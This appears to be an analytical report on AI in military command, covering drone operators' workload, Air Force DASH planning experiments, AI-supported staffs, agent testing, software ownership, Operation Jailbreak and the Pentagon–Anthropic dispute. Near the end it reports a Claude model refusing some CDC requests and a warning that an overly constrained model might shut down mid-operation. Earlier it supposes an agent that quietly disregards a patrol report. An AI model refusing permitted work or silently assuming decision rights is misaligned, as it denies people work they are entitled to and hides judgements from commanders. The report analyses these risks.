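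An operator might keep up with many systems by approving everything on the screen. According to Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the U.S. Army's research laboratory, a common premise of the debate on human control is that pressing a button because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, is not acceptable control. Fan-out, the number of systems one person can direct, would therefore be misleading if it counted such approvals, whatever the exact legal standard for human judgement.

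The OFFSET trials provide little evidence on this problem because printed codes represented enemies, civilians and explosives, and the robots' software looked up what each code meant. The operators never had to decide from a blurred image whether someone was a soldier or a farmer. Adams and colleagues expect that less reliable recognition, or even a few live video feeds, could add to the workload.

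### Fewer decisions, earlier decisions and more people

An operator can approve some attacks as a group. If ten military trucks are travelling in one column, checking the column as a whole might take a minute instead of five. This is reasonable as long as the vehicles are alike. If one is an ambulance, the operator needs to see it separately. The software therefore has to flag differences within the group, because an operator who has to open all ten images to look for an ambulance saves very little time.

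A commander can also approve an area and a set of conditions in advance. Before dusk, the brigade commander might allow attacks on armoured vehicles at the ford between midnight and four, but none near the hospital. Madison and colleagues include rules of engagement and predefined objectives, targets and restrictions in a framework for keeping humans in control. Approving attacks in advance gives the commander time to think carefully and consult others, which is impossible when ten requests arrive at once.

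The situation may change after the commander gives advance approval. If friendly troops capture an armoured vehicle and drive it back across the ford at two, it still meets the conditions. The commander can cancel the approval, but a drone that has lost its link won't receive the message. Advance approval is therefore safest for a small area, a short time and targets that the drone can recognise reliably. Every extra hour saves the operator work but makes the commander's assumptions more likely to be out of date.

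The remaining option is to share the decisions among several people. With three people checking the ten trucks, the last truck would wait 90 seconds and travel 1 km. But a force that keeps three people ready for the busiest minute loses some of the savings expected from a high fan-out. They could do other work in the meantime if they could drop it at once. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, who studied several operators sharing a set of robots, found evidence in a simulation that operators may be more effective when they work below full capacity. That is a reason to treat some idle time as useful rather than fill all of it by giving each person more drones.

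Sharing control also creates work. In OFFSET's last shift, the two operators divided the town between them. One, whose measured workload stayed normal throughout, said sharing had made the job easier. The other felt busier because they had to explain what they were doing and work out which operator had caused an event near the boundary.

Handing over drones mid-mission is technically possible. Sampson (2026), in *US Marine Corps tests using helicopter as mobile drone command center*, describes a test in which troops launched an attack drone from the ground and passed control to operators in a helicopter miles away. Taking over many drones at once may be harder. Hunt and colleagues showed 34 volunteers short clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones and asked which colour of drone had disappeared. Accuracy changed little when the number of drones changed by two or four between clips, but fell when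 the number rose by eight.

Hunt and colleagues tested only how well people could watch drones, a task software could largely do for them. Still, an overloaded operator on the river would do better to hand two or three drones to a colleague early than to hand over eight in a crisis. The colleague would also need to know which targets the operator had already checked and which approvals were about to expire.

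## What AI in headquarters does to commanders' decisions

Staff officers at brigade headquarters increasingly use software to draw up plans. Planning tools match weapons to targets and propose courses of action, which are outline plans for a commander to compare and choose from. Supporters think the tools improve decisions because a staff can consider more options in less time. Sceptics reply that a plan made quickly can still be bad. The tools have also caused a dispute about authority, because they could let a general run every company's battle or let a captain plan an operation that used to need a general's staff.

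### Planning against the clock in Las Vegas

The fullest public figures come from the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of U.S. Air Force experiments in Las Vegas. Over two weeks, companies write software for one small part of a headquarters' work. Air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, help improve the software and then work through a simulated battle with and without it. The first experiment, in April 2025, covered how a crew works out what it could and should do about something it has detected, according to SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*.

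In a U.S. Air Force experiment in July 2025, six companies and one military team had to pick the best available weapon for a target. Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 options for about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025).

The software was clearly faster than the crews, but the reported figures are too inconsistent to show by how much. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force recalls that the software took about eight seconds and the crews took 16 minutes, which would make the software 120 times as fast. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the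 experiments, puts the figure at 16 times, and a battle manager estimates that the unaided task took ten minutes.

Ohlund said the software made errors about as often as people did. About 70 per cent of one company's recommendations were valid, and a single correction would have raised that above 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, 90 of the 300 options for each problem would be invalid. The tools ranked their options, so nobody had to read all 300, but the published figures don't show how often an invalid option came top. General Claude gave the example of software choosing a heat-seeking weapon without accounting for cloud.

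In the third experiment, in the autumn of 2025, operators from the United States, Canada and Britain had to produce whole courses of action for problems such as planning an airstrike, finding new bases for aircraft after an attack and protecting a drifting Navy ship. They typically took about 19 minutes, and evaluators judged 48 per cent of their options "viable and tactically valid". Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the software took less than a minute and the best tool scored 97 per cent.

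This comparison sets the best of several tools against people working outside their usual roles. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that he had deliberately made the problems unfamiliar (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, 2026). Most of the operators knew air operations but also had to use naval, space and electronic weapons, and one had only two years' training. They worked with unclassified stand-ins for their normal systems and data. Both the operators and the software received about 20 pages of guidance and weapons data, and the operators forgot parts of it under pressure.

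The company with the best tool had also reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance so that its software could use them. A headquarters would probably have to repeat some of that work whenever its data changed. A fairer test would give the same problems to an experienced joint staff using its own systems. The software might still do better, because it stores performance data for every missile, which is an advantage in a crisis, but probably by a smaller margin.

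Producing courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for developing an executable plan. If software did all 13 and got each one right 97 per cent of the time, about 67 per cent of the finished plans would be free of errors, assuming that the errors were unrelated and nobody caught them. In May 2026 the Air Force began to connect the steps by linking three tools from different companies. One identified objects, another matched weapons or other resources to them, and a third proposed courses of action. A captain whose team had needed up to an hour for one task said the team could now do five or six in that time. Ohlund described these early results in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management experiment* while his team was still analysing the data.

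The published accounts of the 2025 experiments describe evaluators scoring options, rather than an enemy who studies a plan and reacts to it. On the river, software might always send the nearest drone after a truck. Each response would be sensible, but an enemy who noticed the pattern could use one truck as bait and send the rest across the stretch the drone had left. The experiments also largely left out weather. Organisers of the third experiment had to announce airfield closures and delays themselves because the simulation could not fully include them, even though cloud had caused problems for the software in July.

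The Air Force has started to address this. In experiments in the summer of 2026, crews faced rules of engagement that changed during the scenario. Ohlund said the experiments were moving beyond "simple, reactive scenarios" and would continue to draw on game theory, the mathematics of opponents who respond to one another. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the tools freed up operators' attention, but gives no figures for the quality of their plans.

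### Twenty people in a targeting cell

The U.S. Army's 18th Airborne Corps has used AI in a headquarters for longer. It developed its version of Maven through Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that starts with simple simulations and ends with units firing at practice targets. *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that about 20 people in the corps's targeting cell matched the performance of a cell with more than 2,000 staff in the Iraq War (Probasco, 2024).

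Cutting the staff to a hundredth would make a headquarters cheaper and much harder for an enemy to find. But Probasco wanted to explain how the Army and its suppliers built the software, and deliberately left out details of how soldiers use it. Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one exercise in June 2023. Their work supports the productivity claim better than any claim that the smaller cell chose its targets more wisely. The earlier, larger cell was also working in a real war, where targets hid and mistakes could kill civilians.

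The 20 people in the cell also had outside help from at least 21 companies, which worked on the software in a 90-day cycle of development and exercises. When the weather changed, soldiers noticed that an algorithm was performing worse and worked with its developers to improve it. A smaller headquarters still needs people with enough experience and spare time to notice such problems.

Army leaders hoped the software would eventually let units make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to attack or dismiss. If 20 people shared the work, each would make 50 decisions an hour, or one every 72 seconds without a break. That might be plenty of time to decide whether to attack a tank in an open field, but very little if the target is a truck parked beside a hospital.

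### Judging a plan before the battle

An officer can often check from a photograph whether software was right to call something a tank, but *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a study for the US Army War College, points out that officers cannot check a plan this way. Even the outcome may not show whether a plan was good, because one that failed may have been the best available and one that succeeded may have relied on a coincidence in the data. Past accuracy therefore gives a commander less reason to trust software that writes plans than software that recognises vehicles.

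Experienced officers asked whether a plan looks right may favour one that fits what they already believe. Pfaff wants designers to assess the people, software and data together, asking whether the combination makes the battlefield easier to understand, helps people form plausible explanations and improves decisions as new information comes in. Testers could measure the effect on decisions fairly directly by giving a staff new information during an exercise and comparing its plans before and after.

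In Pfaff's hypothetical opening example, software flags a group of armoured vehicles in a valley. They are too spread out to be defending and too irregularly placed to be attacking. The soldiers think the vehicles may be a feint, or may be protecting something valuable such as an air defence system. They then have the software look for radio signals and supply vehicles that would support either explanation. Using software to flag oddities and search quickly, while soldiers work out what the oddities might mean, is more useful than having it fill a screen with 300 options.

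### Three designs for an AI-supported staff

Researchers at CSIS used AI to judge the design of the headquarters itself. Military staffs still resemble Napoleon's, with separate sections for functions such as intelligence, operations and supply. Jensen and Strohmeyer (2025), in *Rethink Napoleonic Staff*, compare three ways of rebuilding them around AI agents:

| Design | What the agents do | What the people do |
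|---|---|---|
| Networked Staff | Each traditional section has its own agent, and the agents pass work to one another | Small teams of specialists review the results before they reach the commander |
| Relational Staff | Competing groups of agents each produce a complete plan | The commander, perhaps with a few aides, compares the plans and chooses |
| Adaptive Staff | Planning agents draft options, and operations agents revise them as conditions change | A small staff guides the planning agents, and the commander steers the staff |

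Experienced officers helped develop and question the designs in three workshops. The researchers then tested the designs against three campaigns from Chinese doctrine: a blockade, a large-scale joint strike and a landing. Chinese forces would try to paralyse American command with cyber attacks, jamming and long-range strikes, so a staff that depended on one building or one network might not last long. Three language models (ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude) evaluated the designs, and their consensus choice was the Adaptive Staff.

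This ranking is weak evidence of how officers would perform because it is based on language models' predictions about each design. The models could easily agree because they were trained on much the same writing, and management writers have praised adaptive organisations with feedback loops for decades. The same caution applies to the finding that smaller staffs produce more workable options, and do so faster.

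The weak points that Jensen and Strohmeyer identify are more convincing than the scores. A Networked Staff can fail if the links between its agents break. A Relational Staff depends on a commander who knows enough to ask the agents the right questions. Jensen and Strohmeyer also recommend several years of war games in which rival designs face the same threats, with annual reports to Congress, which would supply the evidence their study lacks. *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, CSIS's summary of the work, says that the Pentagon's AI office paid for the study and that Strohmeyer works for the AI company Scale AI. The office and Strohmeyer both have reasons to want AI-supported staffs to succeed, which makes independent war games more important.

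### When an agent chooses the sources

AI agents are harder to test than a tool that answers one question, because they choose their own steps. In August 2026 Richard and colleagues set out a framework for testing them, based on a review of 240 published testing practices and about a dozen interviews. The framework uses an assurance case, which consists of a claim about what a system must do, evidence from tests, and an argument that the evidence applies to the system in the field. The researchers think assurance cases for AI agents tend to fail at the argument.

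Testers ordinarily assume that they can define what a system may see and do, that it will behave the same way next week, that parts which work separately will work together, and that an operator can supervise it. AI agents weaken all of these assumptions. An agent can use sources and tools that were not in the test, and its memory changes from one shift to the next. When one agent passes a summary to another, the second agent builds on any mistakes in it.

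For command, the biggest problem is that an agent that chooses its own sources gains decision rights nobody assigned to it. Suppose an agent maintains the brigade's map of the river. When the truck crosses, the agent checks the drone video and the division's radar but skips an evening patrol's written report that the hospital has been moving patients by truck. It labels the truck a probable military vehicle and offers the commander three responses. The commander can choose among them, but the agent has already decided to disregard the patrol's report. In a human staff, an intelligence officer would make that judgement, and the commander would know whom to ask about it.

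Saying that a human stays "on the loop" doesn't solve this, partly because the phrase has two meanings. Many writers use it for a person who watches a system and can interrupt it. Ohlund told SIGNAL Media that it means the computer makes, sorts, ranks and sequences all the recommendations, and the person then makes "some final decisions". An agent that works this way would choose what the commander considers and in what order.

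Richard and colleagues think testers can still support narrower claims. Testers would define the missions and conditions in which an agent may work, enforce limits while it runs, measure how much its behaviour varies between identical runs, and judge the whole sequence of steps as well as the final answer. In the river example, a tester could put the decisive fact in the patrol report, run the case fifty times and record how often the agent opened the report. A test that checked only the final label might pass an agent that guessed correctly without reading the report.

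Richard and colleagues also want approvals to expire, because an agent that has accumulated memories for a month is no longer the same agent that passed the test. Someone would monitor it in service and be responsible for deciding whether to keep using it. This is sensible, but it means a headquarters would need testers for as long as it used the agent. The framework does not cover how to show that officers can supervise agents effectively, a question the paper leaves for later research. Richard and colleagues also acknowledge that classified programmes may already do some of what they recommend.

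### Synthesized command and control

Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University also think that human approval often comes too late. In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*, they point out that by the time a person gets to approve a strike, the software may already have positioned the forces and ranked the targets. Requiring approval at every earlier step would lose the software's speed. They would instead build the commander's priorities and limits into the software to influence all its decisions continuously.

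Their model borrows from signal processing. A(f) represents the software's behaviour, sorted by how quickly its different parts change. The slow parts include the commander's intent and policy limits, and the fast parts include reactions to local events. A weighting function, W(f), strengthens some parts and weakens others, much as an equaliser changes the bass and treble on a stereo. The result, S(f), is what the software actually does. In its simplest form this would be:

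S(f) = W(f) × A(f)

On the river, watching the whole bank would be a slow part and chasing a truck would be a fast one. A commander who expected decoys could give fast reactions a low weight, and the drones would mostly stay on their own stretches. The commander could raise it before a pursuit. This is attractive because one setting would shape hundreds of small decisions that nobody has time to approve.

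An equaliser works on quantities, but many of the limits a commander sets are not quantities. Software can halve the distance a drone moves towards a truck, but the drone either flies over the hospital or it doesn't. Annett and Giordano are exploring fuzzy logic, which represents degrees between yes and no, but the ban on flying over the hospital has to be absolute.

The speed of a change is also a poor guide to its importance. A ceasefire can begin within minutes and must override everything else, but an enemy feint may look just as sudden. A system that holds back sudden changes therefore needs some way to recognise a ceasefire.

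Someone also has to choose the weights. If engineers choose them, they gain the same kind of hidden influence as the agent that skipped the patrol report. If the commander does, he or she needs to know how lowering a weight from 0.5 to 0.3 will change the behaviour of twelve drones at night. Annett and Giordano report no trial, and they use S(f) inconsistently, for the system's actual behaviour in their text and for "supervisory constraints" in their diagram's caption. A simulation could test the idea cheaply by asking commanders to predict what each setting would do and then showing them the result.

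### The case that authority moves up

A slow staff limits how many small units a general can direct. A staff that works on one plan at a time and takes 19 minutes on each produces about three an hour. At one minute per plan it could produce 60, enough for a division commander to start planning for individual companies. American commanders in Vietnam circled above battles in helicopters and gave orders to companies on the ground. A shared map with live video lets many more senior officers do the same from their desks.

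Matei and Reed saw this danger in Delta's view of the whole front. The senior officer usually means well and may know something that the people on the ground do not. But if a division commander watches the truck disappear and directly orders the drone crew to follow it, the brigade commander may not know that the drone has left its stretch of the bank. The crew also learns to wait for instructions from senior officers.

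Software can move decisions up to more senior commanders even when no general wants to interfere. In DASH, tools combined air, naval, space and cyber weapons because the best solution may need several of them. An air battle manager has no authority to use a space or cyber weapon, so Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the battle manager's job is to "package the options for the general". The better the software becomes at finding such combinations, the more plans will need approval from someone senior enough to authorise every part. A force that wants its junior officers to use these plans will have to delegate some of that authority in advance.

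### The case that authority moves down

The same tools give junior leaders knowledge that used to require a large staff. One sergeant at DASH said that when he needed to investigate something, he automatically thought of the RC-135, a crewed reconnaissance aircraft. A satellite might do the job without putting a crew in danger, but he had no training in other services' systems. Software can partly make up for that by suggesting the satellite. If 20 people can do the targeting work that once took 2,000, a brigade might do much of it itself.

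In the War College study, Pfaff argues that knowledge in a headquarters comes from interactions among many people and tools and is not held by a single commander. Data would move between levels in three connected layers: strategic background, the wider operational situation, and reports from the units in contact. A company commander on the river could then see that the division plans to cross there on Thursday, and the division could see that the far bank is busier than it expected. Pfaff thinks the advantage goes to the side that adapts faster, which is not necessarily the side that decides faster.

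This favours delegation as long as the company commander is allowed to act on what they have learned. According to *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026), making Air Force leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will require new doctrine, training and permissions.

Planners' inexperience is a harder problem. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in the third DASH experiment, described some of the software's plans as "about 80% solutions" and said they had increased her trust in it. An experienced planner can supply the rest, but a lieutenant who has never planned a river crossing may not notice that anything is missing, and will learn less about planning if software always writes the first draft. Junior leaders therefore need to practise planning without the tools, as they will also have to do when the network fails.

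The published DASH results do not settle the dispute, because the experiments compared crews with and without software, not different allocations of authority. A useful experiment would give two forces the same tools and the same enemy, but require headquarters to approve every change of plan in the first force and let units in the second act within their commander's limits. Cutting the communications links halfway through would show how much the first force had come to depend on them.

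Until someone runs that experiment, it is safest to assume that software makes both central direction and delegation easier, and that a force will get whichever one its rules and habits encourage. A simple rule would help on the river. The division may watch the brigade's drones at any time, but to move one, it must tell the brigade commander that it is taking control and for how long.

### China's People's Liberation Army

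In China the debate starts instead from doubts about whether commanders are good enough. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) last fought a major war in 1979. Since about 2015 its newspapers have complained of the "five incapables": some officers cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy their troops or deal with the unexpected. Dennis Blasko, a former US Army attaché in Beijing, discusses such self-criticism in *The Chinese Military Speaks to Itself, Revealing Doubts* (2019).

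Software that assesses the situation and recommends a plan could remedy several of these failings, but a commander who cannot judge a situation will also struggle to tell when the software's assessment is wrong. In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), Elsa Kania describes how Chinese military thinkers saw the program AlphaGo's 2016 victory over one of the world's best players of the board game Go as a sign of what AI might do for command in war. Go is a limited guide to war, because its rules are fixed and both players can see the whole board.

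The PLA belongs to the Chinese Communist Party, and party control can reduce the time that AI saves. A political commissar shares the leadership of each unit with its commander, and a party committee makes important decisions collectively, although the commander can act first in an emergency and report afterwards. If software produces a plan in a minute but the committee discusses it for an hour, most of the time saved is lost. Letting the commander approve the plan alone would be faster but would weaken the collective control the party values.

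AI could also strengthen that control by showing senior leaders what distant units are doing. American writers treat this visibility as a temptation generals should resist, but it may be one of AI's main attractions for a party that wants to be sure of its army. The PLA also encourages junior officers to take initiative, but an officer who expects superiors to review every move has good reason to follow the software's recommendation, because a mistake is easier to defend if the approved system recommended it.

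For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles and found Chinese experts who doubted that the PLA had the data, sensors, communications networks and testing it would need to get good advice from AI. The Americans who run DASH would recognise many of these doubts. CSET has since examined thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They are useful evidence of what the PLA wants to buy, but they can't show whether a Chinese commander, with a commissar in the room, would reject an AI system's advice.

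## Who owns the software that directs the force?

A headquarters that plans with software depends on whoever can change that software, connect it to other equipment or stop supplying it. Armed forces usually license such software while the company keeps the code, so a brigade can own its drones and still need a supplier's help to make them work together.

### What a force can own

A force can own some parts of its software and license others:

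| Part | On the river | What the owner can do |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Drone video, sightings and battery levels | Decide who sees it and move it to another product |
| Data formats | The way a sighting records time and position | Let other programs read the data |
| Interfaces | The messages that report a drone's position or send it a route | Connect a new drone or a new planning program |
| Applications | The shared map and the program that divides up the bank | Change what the staff see and how the software plans |
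| AI models | The program that recognises a truck in the video | Retrain it or run it on another computer |
| Right to modify | Permission to teach that program to ignore tractors | Fix a fault without waiting for the supplier |

Owning one part of a system does not mean owning the rest. The brigade may own all its video, but the video is little use to another program if the drone's maker stores it in a format that only the maker's software can read. A company can also open its interfaces while keeping ownership of its code. Anduril owns Lattice, for example, but other companies' products can connect to it. DefenseScoop (2026) quotes a Pentagon notice that calls Lattice both "proprietary" and "open-architecture".

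Soldiers may also be unable to reach data that their own army owns. In April 2026 the U.S. Army opened a Data Operations Center to help units manage their data. Its director, Colonel Reginald Evans, said the center found almost immediately that the Army also had an access problem, because needed data was often behind another security boundary. *Army extends ADOC pilot by a year* (Harper, 2026) reports that the center now solves in days some problems that took about two months at first. The Army has extended the center's pilot to October 2027, but the center still runs on borrowed staff.

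### One closed control station

Suppose the brigade has software that can plan for all twelve drones, but the third make has a closed control station, which does not report its drones' positions to other programs or accept routes from them. The software can therefore direct only eight drones. With a quarter of them on the ground, six are in the air. At 2.5 km each, they cover 15 km of the bank. The staff assign the other 5 km to the third crew by radio.

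At first this works. The third crew has three drones in the air and needs only two, so it has a spare. Then one of the eight drones crashes, and the software can keep only five in the air. That leaves 2.5 km of river unwatched. The spare could cover exactly that length, but it does not appear in the plan. An officer has to notice the gap, call the third crew and read out the new stretch and the hospital boundary.

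A partly open interface would help. *Operation Jailbreak and What Comes Next for Defense Integration* (Bowman, 2026) describes the interface to AV_Halo COMMAND, the control software of the drone maker AeroVironment, where Bowman is chief technology officer. The interface covers discovery (announcing that a vehicle is on the network), telemetry (reporting its position and condition) and flight actions. With discovery and telemetry alone, the brigade's software could show the spare drone and keep others out of its way, but it would need flight actions to move the drone. An interface that accepts routes but not boundaries might be the worst case, because the staff would see a protected hospital on their map while the drone flew without that boundary.

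### One product, common interfaces or a government system

The quickest solution is to buy one integrated product. The vendor has made the map, the planning program and the video work together, and the buyer has one company to call when they fail. Security staff have one system to approve and patch. The buyer can also use the size of the order to negotiate a lower price, but its bargaining power is greatest just before it signs the contract. After that, every unit that trains on the product and every drone that connects to it makes switching more expensive.

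Alternatively, the government can own the interfaces and let companies compete to supply what connects to them. A company with a better planning program could offer it without rebuilding the connection to every drone, and the buyer could drop a supplier that raised its prices. Fortem Technologies' *What Operation Jailbreak Taught Me About the Future of Drone Defense* (2026) argues that connections made this way survive if the Army replaces its command software. Security staff could also disconnect a compromised product and keep the rest running, although each interface gives attackers another possible way in. The government would have to pay people to maintain the interface standard and to work out who is at fault when two compliant products fail together.

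Bondar and Mande go further in their CSIS paper, arguing that the government should own the orchestration layer. They say a private company should not hold such a capability, just as it should not hold the nuclear arsenal. Government ownership would protect the force from a chief executive's decisions and from damage to a supplier's reputation. It would also help when allies refuse to use a particular company's product. Companies would still write the software, but the government could inspect all of the code, change it overnight and give it to another brigade without buying more licences.

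The nuclear comparison is better than it looks, since private contractors run America's nuclear weapons laboratories on the government's behalf. But a warhead design can stay the same for decades, while drone software may need changing within days of the enemy finding a new way to jam it. If only the contractor's engineers understand the code, legal ownership will not help the government much in making those changes in time. State control has had mixed results abroad. Delta developed faster after Ukraine's defence ministry took it over, while Russia's state institutes produced a command system that Russian troops could not rely on.

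### The Army's agreements with Palantir and Anduril

The U.S. Army has signed large agreements with two software suppliers, Palantir and Anduril. The Palantir agreement, signed in 2025, is worth up to $10 billion over ten years. The Anduril agreement, signed in March 2026, is worth up to $20 billion. Nextgov's *Army, Anduril enter into new $20B enterprise agreement* (2026) reports that it combines all 120 of the Army's contracts with Anduril and can last up to ten years. The first five years are a base period, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Army Awards Anduril Contract Worth as Much as $20 billion* (2026). Both agreements set prices in advance, so the Army can order what it needs without negotiating each time.

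The ceilings are not commitments to spend. Anduril's president, Matthew Steckman, told reporters, "There's no money attached to it" (DroneXL, 2026). The first order was for $87 million, less than half of one per cent of the ceiling. That order made Lattice the command software for an Army-run task force that develops defences against drones for the whole Pentagon (Breaking Defense, 2026). Lattice also underlies the Army's Next Generation Command and Control, so Anduril's influence is growing faster than one would expect from the first order.

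Anduril's Lattice software coordinates the company's own Altius drones, as Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes, but the Army also uses it to connect other companies' equipment. Bondar and Mande's complaint that makers' control software serves only their own drones is therefore too harsh in Lattice's case.

A more serious concern is that Anduril sells both drones and Lattice, the software that assigns tasks to them. It could give its own drones the newest functions first and still meet every rule on open interfaces. The Army could check for this by regularly testing Anduril's and competitors' drones on Lattice and comparing what the software can do with each.

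### Operation Jailbreak

In May 2026 the Army tried to open the interfaces of equipment it already owned. Its secretary, Daniel Driscoll, had seen Ukrainian troops in Germany using Delta and decided that American systems were far less integrated. He called the heads of defence companies over about 24 hours, and nine agreed to send engineers to Fort Carson, Colorado, for Operation Jailbreak. DefenseScoop's *Operation Jailbreak* (2026) reports that companies had to pay their own way, leave their salespeople at home and show their interfaces to competitors as well as to the Army. They did not have to hand over the code behind them.

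Driscoll thinks companies had held back because none wanted to go first. Alex Miller, chief technology officer to the Army's chief of staff, also blames the Army, which spent decades buying equipment without seriously requiring it to connect to anything else. Without that requirement, a company that sells mainly to the Army has little reason to open its products.

The first event lasted three weeks. About 600 people from the Army and more than 50 companies took part, and they opened the interfaces of more than 74 systems, according to the U.S. Army's *Army advances historic, first 'Right to Integrate' hackathon* (2026). The Army also created an online marketplace where companies publish and document their interfaces.

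Some of the connections were useful. Bowman says AeroVironment took four days to link AV_Halo COMMAND to an Army air-defence command system, which could then monitor a Switchblade 400 attack drone and give it high-level instructions. Government software also benefited. *CSC2 'Breaks Out' at Historic Army Hackathon, Operation Jailbreak* (Danfelt, 2026) describes how the Army's program for chemical, biological and nuclear warnings began to exchange data with Lattice.

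Engineers removed many of the barriers within weeks once their employers agreed, which is good evidence that those barriers were commercial and contractual. Their speed is weaker evidence that the connections will work in combat. Miller said that by 28 May the Army had sent only "a couple of patches" to the Middle East, and that nobody had used the updated systems offensively because of a lull in the fighting (reported by MeriTalk). The Army still planned to test the newly opened systems in laboratories in Alabama and Maryland before declaring them ready.

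The operation ended in late August after a second large event. Ceder (2026), in *US Army hackathon sets backdrop for an AUSA focused on autonomy*, quotes the Army's claim that it had proved that equipment from different companies can exchange data "seamlessly". The count of opened interfaces is limited evidence for that claim. A common interface should remove the need to test all 2,701 possible pairs of the 74 systems, but the Army still needs to test the combinations that units will use, under jamming and when one company has updated its software and another hasn't.

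It is also unclear how the Army will keep the interfaces open. Companies took part voluntarily, and Miller described the Army's approach as "all carrot". A spokesperson did not tell DefenseScoop how the Army would deal with a company that refused to cooperate or took ideas from a competitor. The Army's acquisition chief, Brent Ingraham, has since made the ability to connect a condition of all future purchases, according to SOFX. That gives the Army leverage when it buys new drones, but not over the four with the closed control station that the brigade already has.

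Bondar and Mande call Operation Jailbreak a step in the right direction but "a patch on a fragmented architecture". That criticism is fair if the Army stops there. In practice, the Army is now combining two approaches, with one company's product, Lattice, at the centre and common interfaces around it. The interfaces give the Army real bargaining power only if it could replace Lattice. It could test this by swapping in a competitor's software at an exercise and counting how many connections still worked.

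### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Common interfaces do not determine what a supplier allows its customers to do. In 2026 the Pentagon had a public dispute over this with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute that followed over its terms of use. Anthropic's terms for military users prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. It also said that dropping these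 limits would contradict its values.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders on 24 February that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never have a veto over the department. He gave them three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If they refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. In early March Hegseth made the designation formal, and the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

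Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and misused the first law. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

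The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the second law. In April it declined to suspend the designation, saying Anthropic faced "a relatively contained risk of financial harm", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause an operation to fail.

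Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but Lin blocked the government-wide ban and the order against contractors. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree to do so.

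In late October, Toh and Mullins wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (2026) that the military was using OpenAI's models more widely, but that it was unclear whether it had found an adequate replacement for Claude. They also wrote that the military was still struggling to remove Claude from important systems, although the reports they cite for this are from March.

### Can a supplier's limits bind a commander?

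The best argument for the Pentagon is that the commander, not the software company, answers for an operation. Congress, the courts and the military's own rules already limit what the commander may order. If every supplier added its own limits, an order that passed through a map, a planning program and a language model might have to satisfy three contracts, and an officer cannot stop to consult a lawyer about each one. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier of critical AI may criticise the government or decline its business, but that keeping control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations.

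The counterargument is that a supplier can limit its product without taking command, just as a manufacturer that rates a bridge for 40 tonnes does not decide where the army will cross. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier. On this view, the Pentagon can look for a different product if it dislikes the terms. Anthropic's lawyers now argue that the appeals ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

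The bridge comparison covers only part of Anthropic's position. Whether a model is reliable enough is partly a technical question, so the Pentagon could test Claude, disagree with Anthropic and accept the risk, as it does with other equipment. But Anthropic's objection to surveillance was also about what it was willing to help with, which no test can settle. The Pentagon could more easily accept such a refusal from one of several suppliers than from the only one whose model works on a classified network. Claude was the first model on those networks, which made each side's threat to walk away more serious.

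How a limit takes effect also matters, because a contract can prohibit a use without physically preventing it. Anthropic's two restrictions were contractual, and Lin found that the company could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or enforce the restrictions technically. If a limit comes from a model's training, the model itself may refuse an order. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A company with remote access to its product could even switch it off.

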